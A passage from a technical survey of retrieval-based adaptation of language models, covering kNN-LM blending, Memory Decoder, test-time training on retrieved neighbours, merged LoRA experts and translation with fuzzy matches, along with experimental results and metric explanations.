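The vectors capture much more than the last few words. In one of Khandelwal and colleagues' examples, an article about the first New Zealand rugby team to tour Britain reaches the words "a significant impact on the". The model gave the correct next word, "development", a probability of 0.124. Several neighbours also ended in "impact on the", but almost all the weight, 0.998, went to one about the same team's captain, which was followed by "development". Mixing in a simple model based on short word sequences, without the vectors, improved perplexity by only 0.2.

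Khandelwal and colleagues tested the method with a 247-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia articles. Using the same articles as the datastore lowered its perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. They also trained a model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and gave it a datastore of 3 billion tokens. Its perplexity was 13.73, compared with 15.17 for a model trained on all 3 billion. Searching a text can therefore work better than training on it, at least for a model of this size.

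The test most relevant to adaptation applied a model trained on Wikipedia to novels. Its perplexity was 34.84, and adding a datastore of other novels lowered this to 20.47. A model trained on novels reached 11.89, so the datastore closed a little over 60% of the gap. The best λ was 0.65, compared with 0.25 when the text resembled the model's training data. The higher value makes sense because the model's own predictions are less useful in an unfamiliar domain.

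The gain on familiar text is harder to explain, since the model had already trained on every document in the datastore. To test whether the model had not memorised them well enough, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a second model until it had memorised the whole training set, then mixed its predictions with the original model's. This improved perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the datastore. They suggest that memorising everything makes a model worse at recognising which texts are similar, whereas a datastore can hold the details without weakening that ability.

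Machine translation uses the same formula, but the vector also depends on the sentence being translated (*Angular Dispersion Accelerates k-Nearest Neighbors Machine Translation*, 2025). Blending is less useful for multi-step reasoning, according to research summarised in *kNNProxy* (2026).

### The cost of one entry per token

Putting passages in the prompt requires storing only text, but blending requires storing a vector for every token. The Wikipedia collection in Khandelwal and colleagues' main test has 103 million tokens, and each vector has 1,024 numbers. At four bytes per number, the vectors take up about 420 gigabytes, while the text would fit in less than one. Compressing each vector to 64 bytes reduces this to about 7 gigabytes, but distances computed from the compressed vectors are less exact, and perplexity on the validation articles was 16.5 instead of 16.06.

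The system also has to search at every token. Khandelwal and colleagues sorted the 103 million entries into 4,096 clusters and searched only the 32 nearest clusters, so they didn't have to compare the current vector with every entry. In a later comparison on a 1.5-billion-weight model, blending took 2.17 times as long as the plain model, and retrieval into the prompt took 1.51 times as long. The vectors are specific to the model that computed them, so changing the model means rebuilding the datastore.

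### Learning the mixing weight

Blending needs no access to the weights, so it could adapt a commercial model that users reach only through an API (a connection for sending text and receiving results), provided the API returns embeddings and token probabilities as well as text. In *kNN-Adapter*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed a version for this situation. They observed that the model predicts some tokens better and the datastore others, so a single λ is a poor compromise. The adapter learns a separate λ for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. It also learns a temperature t that divides the distances, and a higher t makes the neighbours' weights more equal. Training takes less than 20 minutes on one graphics card.

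With the smallest GPT-2, perplexity on novels was 20.22 for the plain model, 12.49 with ordinary blending and 10.35 with the adapter. In the same order, the figures were 18.94, 13.09 and 11.79 for company emails, and 24.61, 14.02 and 12.85 for product reviews. Nearly all of the adapter's advantage came from using a separate λ for each token, since learning one λ for all tokens made almost no difference.

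The learned values are higher for tokens that were rare in GPT-2's training data. This fits Khandelwal and colleagues' observation that blending helps most with rare patterns such as names and dates, but *kNNProxy* cites evidence that the gains come mostly from frequent tokens. Both could be true, since a rare name or date can consist of common tokens.

Some APIs report probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens. Huang and colleagues simulated this by hiding all but the top five. On novels, the plain model's perplexity then rose to 85.83, compared with 20.70 for ordinary blending and 17.39 for the adapter. The plain model's figure overstates the effect of hiding probabilities, because the researchers spread the missing probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary.

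The adapter still reached 12.12 on novels when its datastore held Wikipedia articles instead of novels, so much of the gain did not depend on having text from the right domain. Fine-tuning the whole model worked better than the adapter when there were more than about a million tokens to train on, but the adapter did as well or better with fewer than 10,000. Huang and colleagues ran all of these tests on GPT-2, whose weights are public, and never on a closed model. The method would not work with an API that returns only text.

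### Replacing the datastore with a small model

Memory Decoder removes the search altogether. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Decoder*, first build an ordinary datastore from a domain's texts and compute p_kNN for every position in those texts, leaving out each position's match with itself. They then train a small language model, the memory, to produce these probabilities without the datastore. Its training loss at each position is

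β · KL(p_kNN ‖ p_mem) + (1 − β) · [ −log p_mem(y) ]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the memory's probabilities are from the neighbours', and is 0 when they are the same. The second term is the usual penalty for giving the actual next token y a low probability. Cao and colleagues set β to 0.5. After training, they discard the datastore, run the memory alongside the frozen model and mix the two outputs as kNN-LM does.

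Cao and colleagues compared the methods on Wikipedia text with four sizes of GPT-2, using the same 124-million-weight memory throughout. The perplexities in the table differ from Ram and colleagues' for the same models because the two papers measure perplexity differently.

| Method | 124 million | 345 million | 774 million | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 24.89 | 18.29 | 15.80 | 14.39 |
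| Passages in the prompt | 18.46 | 14.01 | 12.09 | 11.21 |
| Nearest-neighbour blending | 15.62 | 12.95 | 12.21 | 11.30 |
| Memory Decoder | 13.36 | 12.25 | 11.53 | 10.93 |
| Further training of all weights | 14.76 | 12.78 | 11.10 | 10.16 |

Blending was clearly better than the prompt for the smallest model, but the difference was gone by 774 million weights. The memory did better than the retriever it was trained to imitate, perhaps because it also trained on the actual next tokens. Better training material may also have helped, since its datastore came from the largest GPT-2. Further training of all the weights gave the best results for the two larger models, but it lowered the average score on nine other language tasks from 67.5 to 60.8. Using the memory instead raised that average to 69.8.

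One memory can serve many models as long as they split text into the same tokens. Cao and colleagues trained memories with 0.5 billion weights for clinical notes, financial news and refugee rulings, and combined them with Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion weights. Average perplexity fell by 6.17. It fell from 14.30 to 4.06 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and from 5.85 to 3.46 for the largest, so the smallest model with a memory predicted these texts better than the largest one without a memory. Adding a memory made the model take 1.28 times as long to run.

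*Memory Decoder at Scale* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with a datastore of 207 billion entries made from the Pile. Each vector was shortened from 4,096 numbers to 256 before searching, because storing the full vectors at two bytes per number would take about 1.7 petabytes. A 410-million-weight model with a 6.9-billion-weight memory averaged 37.34 across 17 benchmarks, up from 29.86 without the memory. A plain 12-billion-weight model averaged 37.24. In tests on biology, law and finance, a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model averaged 27.9 alone, 31.6 with five retrieved documents in the prompt and 37.9 with a memory for each domain.

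Part of this improvement comes from the way the memory learns. For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained a model of the same size as the memory on the same biology texts in the ordinary way. A 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model scored 13.0 on the biology test when they mixed in this model's output, and 23.2 when they used the memory. On law the difference was much smaller, with 29.1 for the ordinary model and 30.8 for the memory. These results suggest that a model trained to imitate the search can replace a datastore, at least in some domains, although Khandelwal and colleagues had found that a model which memorises its training text can't.

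Memory Decoder is not retrieval under the general scheme, because it does not search D when an input arrives. It uses retrieval only to produce training targets for a second model. The documents affect the output through that model's weights, while the main model stays frozen. The LLM-R retriever also used distillation, but its system still fetched documents for each input. For Memory Decoder, Wei and colleagues found that the second model's most likely token matched that of the retriever it was trained on 87% of the time, but they tested this on positions from the training datastore, so agreement on new text could be lower.

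An operator can add a document to a datastore in moments, delete one, or trace a prediction to the entries behind it. A memory would need more training to add or remove a document, and its predictions can't be traced this way. It can also reproduce its training text. Given the first eight tokens of an answer from the biology training data, Wei and colleagues' memory reproduced the next 16 exactly in 49.7% of cases, while an ordinarily trained model did so in 42.4%. That would be a serious drawback for confidential material such as clinical notes.

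## What happens when the model is briefly trained on the documents?

Unlike prompting and blending, test-time training changes the model's weights, though only for one input. The best-known version is Hardt and Sun's nearest-neighbour method.

### The procedure

For each input, their system does the following:

1. Embed the input with an encoder trained on the Pile.
2. Retrieve the 50 stored texts whose embeddings are closest.
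3. Train the model once on each text, from the nearest to the farthest.
4. Run the adapted model on the input.
5. Restore the original weights.

In its simplest form, a training step changes the weights θ like this:

θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − η ∇L(θᵢ₋₁; dᵢ)

Here θ₀ is the model's original set of weights, dᵢ is the i-th nearest text, and L is the model's prediction error on that text. The gradient ∇L measures how the error would change with a small change in each weight, and η sets how far the weights move to reduce it. Hardt and Sun used very small steps (η = 0.00002 for GPT-2) and the standard Adam optimizer, which adjusts the step for each weight. A text longer than the model's context window is split into chunks, with one step for each, so 50 neighbours can require far more than 50 steps.

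Researchers disagree about whether the order of the retrieved texts matters during training. Hardt and Sun got significantly worse results when they started with the least similar text, and they suggest that the first step should use the best text available. Hübotter and colleagues later found that reversing the order made no difference. If order doesn't matter, a system could train on many texts in parallel, which would save time.

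The datastore has one embedding per sequence, about a thousandth as many as nearest-neighbour blending would need. They still take up 810 gigabytes, or 2.1 terabytes with the text. Hardt and Sun split them across 180 servers. Each server searches its own part, and another program picks the best matches from all the results. A search took 1.35 seconds on average.

### Bits per byte

The usual measure of success for this method is bits per byte:

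BPB = −(1/B) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum is over the tokens of a text, and B is the text's length in bytes. In English, a byte is usually one character. Lower values mean better predictions, as with perplexity, but dividing by bytes allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

Hardt and Sun tested two sizes of GPT-2, with 117 million and 774 million weights, and GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion. The table shows bits per byte for the larger GPT-2 on the whole Pile and on some of its parts. For comparison, the middle column shows the results when they put the neighbours in the prompt and left the weights unchanged.

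| Text | Original model | Neighbours in the prompt | After training on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Pile | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| Program code (GitHub) | 1.95 | 1.88 | 0.51 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.15 |
| Company emails | 1.44 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| School maths problems | 1.43 | 1.42 | 0.99 |
| Wikipedia | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Web pages | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Novels (BookCorpus2) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

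Training reduced bits per byte by about 20% on the whole Pile. A 100-byte passage therefore takes 85 bits to encode instead of 107, so the adapted model assigns it a probability 2²², or about four million, times higher. The same change looks larger as perplexity. If a token averages four bytes, perplexity per token falls from about 19 to about 11. Percentages from papers that use different measures are therefore not comparable.

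Most of the gain came from the first 20 neighbours. Training on neighbours made the predictions for novels slightly worse. GPT-Neo, which had already trained on the Pile, gained much less than GPT-2. Its bits per byte on code fell to 75% of the original value, while the larger GPT-2's fell to 26%.

### Did the search reveal the answer?

In the main experiments, the system searched with the same text that the model then had to predict. It could therefore pick neighbours because they resembled the words being tested, which a system in real use could not do. To measure the effect, Hardt and Sun cut each test text in half, searched with the first half and measured predictions only on the second. With the small GPT-2, bits per byte on the whole Pile fell to 83% of the original value, compared with 82% without the split. The results for individual kinds of text rarely changed by more than 1%.

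So the overlap explains very little of the gain, but the check does not rule out help from near-copies. If the datastore contains a copy of the test document, searching with the first half will retrieve the copy, and the model will then train on the second half too. This could affect results on the few test texts with an almost exact match.

### Training compared with prompting

Putting neighbours in the prompt barely helped in the table above, with 1.06 bits per byte compared with 1.07 for the plain model. Ram and colleagues got large gains from passages in the prompt, but their system used short passages and kept replacing them to match the latest text, whereas Hardt and Sun retrieved whole documents once and put in as much as would fit. A text in the Pile averages about 6,200 bytes, or roughly 1,500 tokens, and GPT-2's window holds only about 1,000, so there often would not have been room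 for even one complete neighbour.

Hübotter and colleagues repeated the comparison with 50 texts chosen by SIFT. With the small GPT-2, putting the texts in the prompt reduced bits per byte to 89.3% of the original value, while training on them reduced it to 73.2%. With Phi-3, a newer model with 3.8 billion weights, and a window of 4,096 tokens, the figures were 87.1% for the prompt and 85.7% for training, a difference within the margin of error.

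The Phi-3 average combines very different results for different kinds of text. On maths problems, the prompt did not help (100.8%), while training reduced bits per byte to 75.3%. On code, the figures were 71.3% for the prompt and 46.5% for training. The prompt did better than training by two to four points on Wikipedia, web pages and medical abstracts. These figures come from only about 180 test texts, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

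The original finding that prompting hardly helps therefore doesn't hold for Phi-3, and it is unclear how well prompting would work with a long context window. Fifty average texts from the Pile come to about 75,000 tokens, which many current models can process at once but Phi-3 could not in this test. Neither paper put all the documents used for training into the prompt. More room might not help on maths, where adding the texts that did fit made no difference to any of the three models that Hübotter and colleagues tested. They also point out that the computation for a prompt grows with the square of its length, whereas the computation for training grows in proportion to the amount of text.

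Two other comparisons in the original paper are less conclusive. Hardt and Sun did not have the resources to build a token-level datastore for the whole Pile, so they tested a crude form of blending that used the same neighbours for every token. It reached 0.99 bits per byte, but this is weak evidence of how the full method would perform. They also tried dynamic evaluation, which trains on the first half of the input and needs no datastore. It reached 1.03 overall but beat training on neighbours for two collections of books and for video subtitles. In long texts like these, the opening may be a better guide to the rest than text from other documents.

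### The reproduction

Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated part of the experiment at the University of Washington. They had less computing power, so they used 20 neighbours and seven parts of the Pile. With the small GPT-2, bits per byte fell to 51% of the original value on GitHub code, 68% on European Parliament proceedings, 69% on emails and 75% on maths, but only to 93% on Wikipedia and 96% on books. In the first experiment, which used 50 neighbours, the figures were 36% for GitHub code and 59% for European Parliament proceedings.

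Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to using fewer neighbours. They may also have used a smaller datastore, since they don't make clear whether they searched all 30 files of the Pile or only one. With the larger GPT-2, their result on code was 27%, almost the same as the original 26%. The main finding has therefore held up in an independent test, although that test used the original authors' code.

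The reproduction also confirmed that the method can fail on a model already trained on similar material. GPT-Neo's bits per byte rose to 113% of their original value on European Parliament proceedings and 101% on maths. In the original paper, both figures were 101%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a newer model, a 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Its bits per byte on maths problems fell to 78% of its original value. They had expected little improvement because it was already good at maths. They suggest that its training in step-by-step reasoning looked quite different from the short problems in the Pile. The model's developers have not disclosed its training data, so no one can check whether it had already seen those problems.

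Running times varied widely. On an older graphics card, the small GPT-2 took about 13 seconds for each Wikipedia article, 21 seconds for each code file and 733 seconds (over 12 minutes) for each book. On a faster card, the reasoning model took about 130 seconds for each maths text. Only about five of those seconds were spent searching, so a faster search would have made little difference. Few people would wait that long for a chatbot to start answering, although Hardt and Sun note that some uses, such as generating code overnight, don't need an immediate response.

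### Cheaper training

One way to save time is to do less work in each step. Khamis and Maalouf (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Finetuning of LLMs via Convex Reconstruction and Gradient Caching*, start with the 200 nearest neighbours and look for a weighted average of their embeddings pᵢ that comes close to the input's embedding q. They minimise

| q − Σ wᵢ pᵢ |²

where the weights wᵢ are at least 0 and sum to 1. The search starts with the nearest text and keeps adding whichever one best fills the remaining gap. A near-copy of a text already chosen fills almost none of it, so the method tends to skip duplicates. The weights then become numbers of training steps. With 20 steps to spend, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would give 10 steps on the first text, 6 on the second and 4 on the third. Because steps on the same text come one after another, the system can compute a gradient once and use it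 twice.

On an A100, a data-centre graphics card, this method reduced GPT-2's bits per byte to 74.5% of the original value in 1.75 seconds. Nearest neighbours and SIFT both reached about 78% in the same time. With 50 steps, this method reached 67.7% in 3.8 seconds, while SIFT reached 65.9% in 6.4 seconds. SIFT therefore gives better predictions if the user can wait. The times seem to leave out the initial search for the 200 candidates. Without a graphics card, 20 steps took almost four minutes.

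*Local Mixtures of Experts* moves nearly all the training to an earlier stage. Bertolissi, Hübotter and colleagues (2025), in *Local Mixtures of Experts*, sort the datastore into clusters of similar texts before any user arrives and train a separate "expert" on each. An expert is a LoRA adapter (for "low-rank adaptation"), a small set of extra weights that developers can train and store while leaving the model's own weights alone. When an input arrives, the system compares its embedding φ* with the average embedding φₖ of each cluster and gives expert k a weight of

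wₖ = exp(φₖ · φ* / β) / Σⱼ exp(φⱼ · φ* / β)

A lower β gives more weight to the closest clusters. The system subtracts a small threshold from every weight, drops the experts whose weights fall below zero and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. It then adds up the remaining experts' parameters in these proportions and runs the model with the merged adapter.

Suppose there are three experts with similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 to the input, and β is 0.1. Their weights are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. With a threshold of 0.01, the third expert drops out and the others get 0.74 and 0.26.

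Merging ten experts took about 115 milliseconds, roughly the time the model takes to generate 20 tokens. Bertolissi and colleagues estimate that 100 steps of test-time training would take 15 seconds with the same model. The table shows perplexity with 100 experts, ten of them active for each input.

| Method | Wikipedia, Llama-3.2 1B | Wikipedia, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Python code, Llama-3.2 1B | Python code, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
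|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.67 | 8.57 | 2.61 | 2.34 |
| Fine-tuned on the whole collection | 7.85 | 7.70 | 2.58 | 2.32 |
| Ten merged experts | 7.51 | 7.08 | 2.49 | 2.29 |
| Test-time training on 100 neighbours | 7.56 | 7.23 | 2.44 | 2.18 |

On Wikipedia, the merged experts did slightly better than test-time training. Bertolissi and colleagues suggest that 100 neighbours may leave out some relevant texts, while each expert has trained on thousands. On code, merging achieved about 70% of the gain from test-time training for Llama but only 30% for Qwen. The details of a particular program may matter more for code, and an expert trained on a whole cluster would capture them less precisely.

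This method retrieves weights trained earlier on the documents, so, like Memory Decoder, it consults no documents at inference time. Removing a document requires retraining the expert for its cluster, but not the others. For the Llama model, each expert takes up about 172 megabytes, so 100 of them need about 17 gigabytes. Increasing the number to 1,000 brought no further improvement.

A system can also save computation by training only when training is likely to help, as SIFT does with its stopping rule. *Agentic-TTT* (2026), which is about test-time training in general, trains a policy for when and how to adapt, with a fixed penalty for each adaptation. The paper still describes test-time training as "computationally expensive".

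### Why brief training helps

The usual explanation for gains on text the model has already seen is the model's limited capacity. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) cites an older example of the same effect, in which a linear model can fit a highly nonlinear function if it trains only on points near the one being predicted. No straight line fits the curve y = x² well from x = 0 to x = 10, but near x = 3 the line y = 6x − 9 is almost exact. At x = 3.1, the curve is at 9.61 and the line is at 9.60.

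Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Specialization after Generalization*, develop this into a theory. They assume that a model represents each concept as a direction in its internal vectors. There are many more concepts (d₁) than the vectors have dimensions (d₂), so the directions overlap. The model's last layer uses one set of weights to interpret them all, and a change that helps it interpret one concept can make it worse at interpreting another. Any single input involves only a few concepts, s, and its neighbours mostly share them. Training on the neighbours can therefore make the last layer interpret those few correctly, while making it worse at interpreting concepts that don't matter for this input.

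In an idealised case, they show that a model trained on everything has an average error of 1 − d₂/d₁. With 10,000 concepts and 1,000 dimensions, that is 0.9, hardly better than the error of 1 from always answering zero. For a model trained on k neighbours, the error is at most proportional to

σ² s log(d₁/s) / k

where σ² measures the noise in the training data. The total number of concepts now matters only through its logarithm. The result requires that the neighbours really do share a few concepts, which becomes less likely as k grows.

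Experiments with images support this assumption. Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues used a second network to break an image model's vectors into concepts. A typical set of 50 neighbours involved about 180 concepts, but a classifier limited to about 40 of them was as accurate as one without the limit.

The theory also predicts that larger models gain less, because they have more room for separate concepts. In tests on the Pile with Qwen2.5 models, the gain shrank as the models grew. The evidence from Llama-3.2 is less clear. In the SIFT experiments, Hübotter and colleagues reduced bits per byte from 0.697 to 0.606 for the model with 1 billion weights and from 0.640 to 0.557 for the one with 3 billion. The absolute gain was slightly smaller for the larger model, but both reductions were 13%. Neither set of experiments applied test-time training to language models with more than about 7 billion weights,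 so the gain for today's largest models could be much smaller.

Hübotter and colleagues found that training only the last layer of GPT-2 gave a large part of the improvement, which also fits the theory. Most of the adaptation may therefore come from using existing features differently rather than learning new ones, as in Bottou and Vapnik's digit recogniser.

Limited capacity doesn't explain all the results, however. GPT-Neo is small, so it should have had plenty to gain from specialising, yet its predictions for maths and parliamentary proceedings did not improve. The training steps may have been too large for a model that had already adjusted to these texts, but neither Hardt and Sun nor Zhou and colleagues tested this.

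Restoring the weights is essential if the model improves on one input by getting worse on others. Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues tested classifiers adapted to single images on an entire test set. For photographs, accuracy was 77.0%, compared with 78.3% for the ordinary classifier. For handwritten digits, it fell from 98.6% to 36.4%, presumably because most neighbours of a 7 are also 7s, so a classifier adapted to a 7 loses its ability to recognise other digits.

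### What lower perplexity means for users

Bits per byte and perplexity measure how well a model predicts existing text, and are less informative about whether its own answers are useful. Both average over all tokens, so a single decisive word hardly affects them. Suppose a 400-byte answer depends on the word "not", and the adapted model gives that word a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.5. This adds 3.3 bits, or about 0.008 bits per byte. The average gain on the Pile was 0.22 bits per byte, so the score could improve a great deal even though the model had become likely to give the opposite answer.

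The large gains on code call for particular caution. Program files contain many predictable parts, such as licence notices and lists of imported libraries, and a model can learn these from related files without getting better at writing a working function. The tests also supply the correct preceding text at every token. In real use, the model continues from its own output, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

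Hardt and Sun acknowledge that they measured only perplexity and call for tests of complete programs. When the later papers counted right answers, the gains were small. Bertolissi and colleagues tested merged experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and university subjects. Their Llama model, already fine-tuned on practice questions, scored 48.1%, and merging 15 experts raised this to 49.0%. Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues found that test-time training raised the accuracy of their image classifiers by about one percentage point on photographs and less than half a point on digits, where there was little room to improve.

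## How well does it work in machine translation?

Researchers have tested adaptation by retrieval most thoroughly in machine translation, partly because the datastores already exist. Professional translators keep a translation memory, a store of earlier sentences with their approved translations. When a new sentence resembles an old one, the software shows the old translation for the translator to edit. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Neural Machine Translation with Monolingual Data* (Bouthors, Crego and colleagues, 2026) cites work on this idea from as early as 1978.

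The texts are also repetitive. Leaflets, contracts and manuals reuse the same sentences with small changes, so a translation memory often contains a sentence close to the next one to be translated. And translations are fairly easy to score, because software can compare thousands of outputs with existing human translations, while answers to open questions usually have no such reference.

### Fuzzy matches

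A fuzzy match is a stored sentence that is similar but not identical to the one to be translated. A common way to measure the similarity is to count edits:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer sentence)

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word. "Tell your doctor if you develop a rash" and "Tell your doctor if you develop a fever" have eight words each and differ in one, so their similarity is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. Systems also use BM25 or embeddings to find matches. Bouthors and colleagues note that word-based methods often work better than embeddings for translation, because a stored sentence that shares a rare word with the input usually contains the right translation of that word.

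They expect retrieval to work well in a domain when the datastore is large enough to offer a real choice and its texts are similar enough that good matches exist. The datastore can also hold text only in the target language, without translations. Bouthors and colleagues searched such text using encoders that give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings. Examples found this way raised the BLEU scores of one translation model by about three points.

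### From trained systems to prompts

Early neural translation systems had to be trained to use matches. In *Neural Fuzzy Repair*, Bulté and Tezcan (2019) gave a translation model each sentence together with the translation of its closest fuzzy match, both in training and in use. Moerman, Tezcan and Macken (2026), in *Multilingual Communication in the Asylum Context*, put the minimum data for this method at about 300,000 sentence pairs. Bulté and Tezcan consider the method promising for translators who have a large translation memory and expect some repetition.

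Other researchers changed the model's weights for each sentence. In *Multi-Domain Neural Machine Translation through Unsupervised Adaptation* (2017), Farajian, Turchi and colleagues retrieved training sentences similar to the input and briefly fine-tuned the model on them before translating. Hardt and Sun applied this approach, called test-time training, to language models six years later. The adapted system outperformed both the general model and separate models optimised for each domain. ModernMT, a translation system now owned by the company Translated, adopted the method and combined it with a memory for the user's own translations. According to Moerman and colleagues, the open-source version has not been updated since 2021, and it is unclear how closely the current commercial product follows it.

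In 2021, Khandelwal and a different group of colleagues extended nearest-neighbour blending to translation as kNN-MT. The leaflet translator that retrieves several tokens at once is a faster version of kNN-MT. *Enhancing Neural Machine Translation Through Target Language Data* (Reheman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies blending to similar sentences in the target language, for domains with few existing translations.

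Large language models made it possible to use a simpler method, putting the fuzzy matches in the prompt. Moslem and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and a memory of 3,070 segments. According to a summary by Moerman and colleagues, the matches improved the translations significantly, and their similarity to the input mattered more than their number.

### ChrF and COMET

Most of the results below are ChrF or COMET scores. ChrF compares sequences of characters in the output with those in a human translation, the reference. P is the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the output. With the usual settings,

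ChrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

where P and R are averages over sequences of one to six characters. R has more influence than P, so leaving something out costs more than adding something. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the reference is the single word "rash" and the output is "rashes". Every sequence in "rash" also occurs in "rashes", so R is 1. Of the sequences in "rashes", 4 of the 6 single letters also occur in "rash", as do 3 of the 5 pairs, 2 of the 4 triples and 1 of the 3 sequences of four. P is the average of these shares, 0.525, and ChrF is 85. A score based on whole words would give no credit. Partial credit is useful for languages in which a word can take many endings. A variant called chrF++ also counts single words and pairs of words.

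COMET is a neural network trained to predict how human judges would rate a translation. It can give a high score to a good paraphrase that shares few words with the reference, which is why Li and colleagues preferred it to BLEU. It is less reliable for languages that were rare in its training data. ChrF and COMET points are not comparable.

Automatic scores can also hide complete failures. In *Neural Machine Translation Models Can Learn to be Few-shot Learners*, Reinauer, Simianer and colleagues (2023) gave an ordinary English–German translation model the most similar stored pair along with each sentence, without first training it to use examples. On texts from three companies, its average BLEU score rose from 44.2 to 56.7 and its COMET score stayed at 0.892. Yet the model returned nothing for about 8.5% of sentences, which never happened without the examples. After fine-tuning on news articles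 with retrieved examples, the model reached 57.5 BLEU and 0.907 COMET.

### Law, medicine and the Koran

Li and colleagues compared retrieval with its main alternatives on German-to-English translation in three domains, with about 2,000 test sentences each. The law datastore held 464,295 sentence pairs, the Koran datastore held 16,775, and the medical datastore was between them in size. For each test sentence, BM25 selected three pairs to include in the prompt. Using ten instead changed COMET by only about 0.3.

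The experiment varied whether the prompt contained demonstrations or a list of terms with their possible translations, and whether these came from the datastore or from the model itself. Li and colleagues had a language model extract the dictionary of terms from the stored sentence pairs, so the retrieved terms and demonstrations drew on the same texts. In the generated versions, the model wrote three sentence pairs or a list of terms before it translated. The table gives COMET scores for Gemma-2, which has 27 billion weights, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

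| Model and domain | Nothing added | Retrieved terms | Retrieved demonstrations | Generated terms | Generated demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, law | 84.8 | 85.9 | 88.6 | 85.2 | 86.0 |
| Gemma, medicine | 85.2 | 87.8 | 89.9 | 87.1 | 88.1 |
| Gemma, Koran | 75.1 | 74.6 | 76.7 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| Gemini, law | 86.6 | 86.9 | 89.3 | 86.7 | 87.2 |
| Gemini, medicine | 88.2 | 88.5 | 89.9 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
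| Gemini, Koran | 76.3 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 76.9 | 76.7 |

By these scores, retrieved demonstrations added an average of 3.4 points for Gemma and 1.5 for Gemini, while generated demonstrations added 1.7 and 0.5. (Li and colleagues' text gives 1.8 for Gemini's retrieved demonstrations and 2.3 for Gemma's generated ones, which doesn't match their table.) With retrieved demonstrations, Gemma did better in all three domains than Gemini did without demonstrations. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the stronger model, gained less than half as much as Gemma. Current models are far stronger, so they could gain even less.

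Li and colleagues conclude that demonstrations consistently beat terms and that retrieval consistently beats generation. That holds for law and medicine, but not for Gemini on the Koran, where retrieved demonstrations made almost no difference and the best score came from terms the model had generated itself. Retrieved terms made the Koran translations worse with both models. Li and colleagues found that many frequent German terms in the Koran data had several equally valid translations. "Peinigung", for example, is "chastisement" in one verse and "affliction" in another, so a list of both doesn't help the model choose.

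### Why the examples mainly convey style

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the retriever takes a German question about the risks of a vaccine, "Welche Risiken sind mit Poulvac FluFend H5N3 RG verbunden?", and finds the same question about two other medicines, each translated as "What risks are associated with" followed by the name. These pairs contain no information about the vaccine, but they show that the publisher writes "What risks are associated with" rather than, say, "What are the dangers of".

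Li and colleagues attributed most of the gain to style, based on a masking experiment that reduced such pairs to templates like "What … are associated with …?" The table gives the experiment's full COMET scores.

| Added to the prompt | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.6 | 88.2 |
| Terms from the whole dictionary | 86.9 | 88.4 |
| Terms from the three retrieved pairs | 87.4 | 88.7 |
| Retrieved pairs with the terms masked | 88.6 | 89.7 |
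| Full retrieved pairs | 89.5 | 90.2 |

The templates alone produced 2.0 of the 2.9 points gained on law and 1.5 of the 2.0 points on medicine. The gains from terms alone and templates alone add up to almost exactly the gain from the full pairs, which suggests that the two contribute independently.

Earlier work by Tan and colleagues, which Li and colleagues cite, supports this. They found that translations made without examples already conveyed the meaning and differed mainly in word choice and sentence structure. Giving the model only English sentences, without the German originals, achieved about 70% of the gain from full pairs. Matching a publisher's phrasing helps a translator who has to follow a house style, but may make little difference to a reader who only wants to understand the text.

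If style matters most, a few fixed examples from the right domain should also help, and they did. Li and colleagues gave the model the same six pairs for every sentence in a domain. With Gemini, this raised the medical score from 88.2 to 89.1, a little over half the gain from retrieval. The law score rose by 0.6 points, less than a quarter of the 2.7 points gained with retrieval. Legal texts may vary more in style, or depend more on set phrases that six examples can't cover.

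The fixed examples also did about as well as demonstrations the models generated themselves, so generating new ones for each sentence brought little benefit. When Gemini had no sample pairs to imitate, the demonstrations it generated even lowered its medical score, from 88.2 to 83.8.

### A memory of 358 sentences

Li and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of stored sentences for law and medicine, while Moerman and colleagues tested whether fuzzy matches still help with a very small memory. Their texts came from a project that translates messages for residents of asylum reception centres in Belgium, such as reminders about appointments or a ban on leaving bicycles in the corridor. Professional translators had put 200 English messages into 14 languages. Half of the messages (358 sentences) became the translation memory, and the other half was the test set.

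An encoder found the stored English sentences closest to each test sentence. For "You have an appointment at the medical unit on 2 October at 10:00", the three best matches were as follows.

| Retrieved sentence | Distance |
|---|---|
| You have a dental appointment at 10:00 on 2 October. | 0.23 |
| You have an appointment with your social worker on Monday … at 14:00. | 0.27 |
| The nurse will see you on the same day between 10:15 and 12:00. | 0.55 |

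Random selection instead returned "From 14:00 to 15:00 on the fourth floor", "Children's Choir On-Track" and a reminder to hand in a contract. The first two fuzzy matches provide nearly the whole translation. The random examples still show how the centre addresses its residents and writes times.

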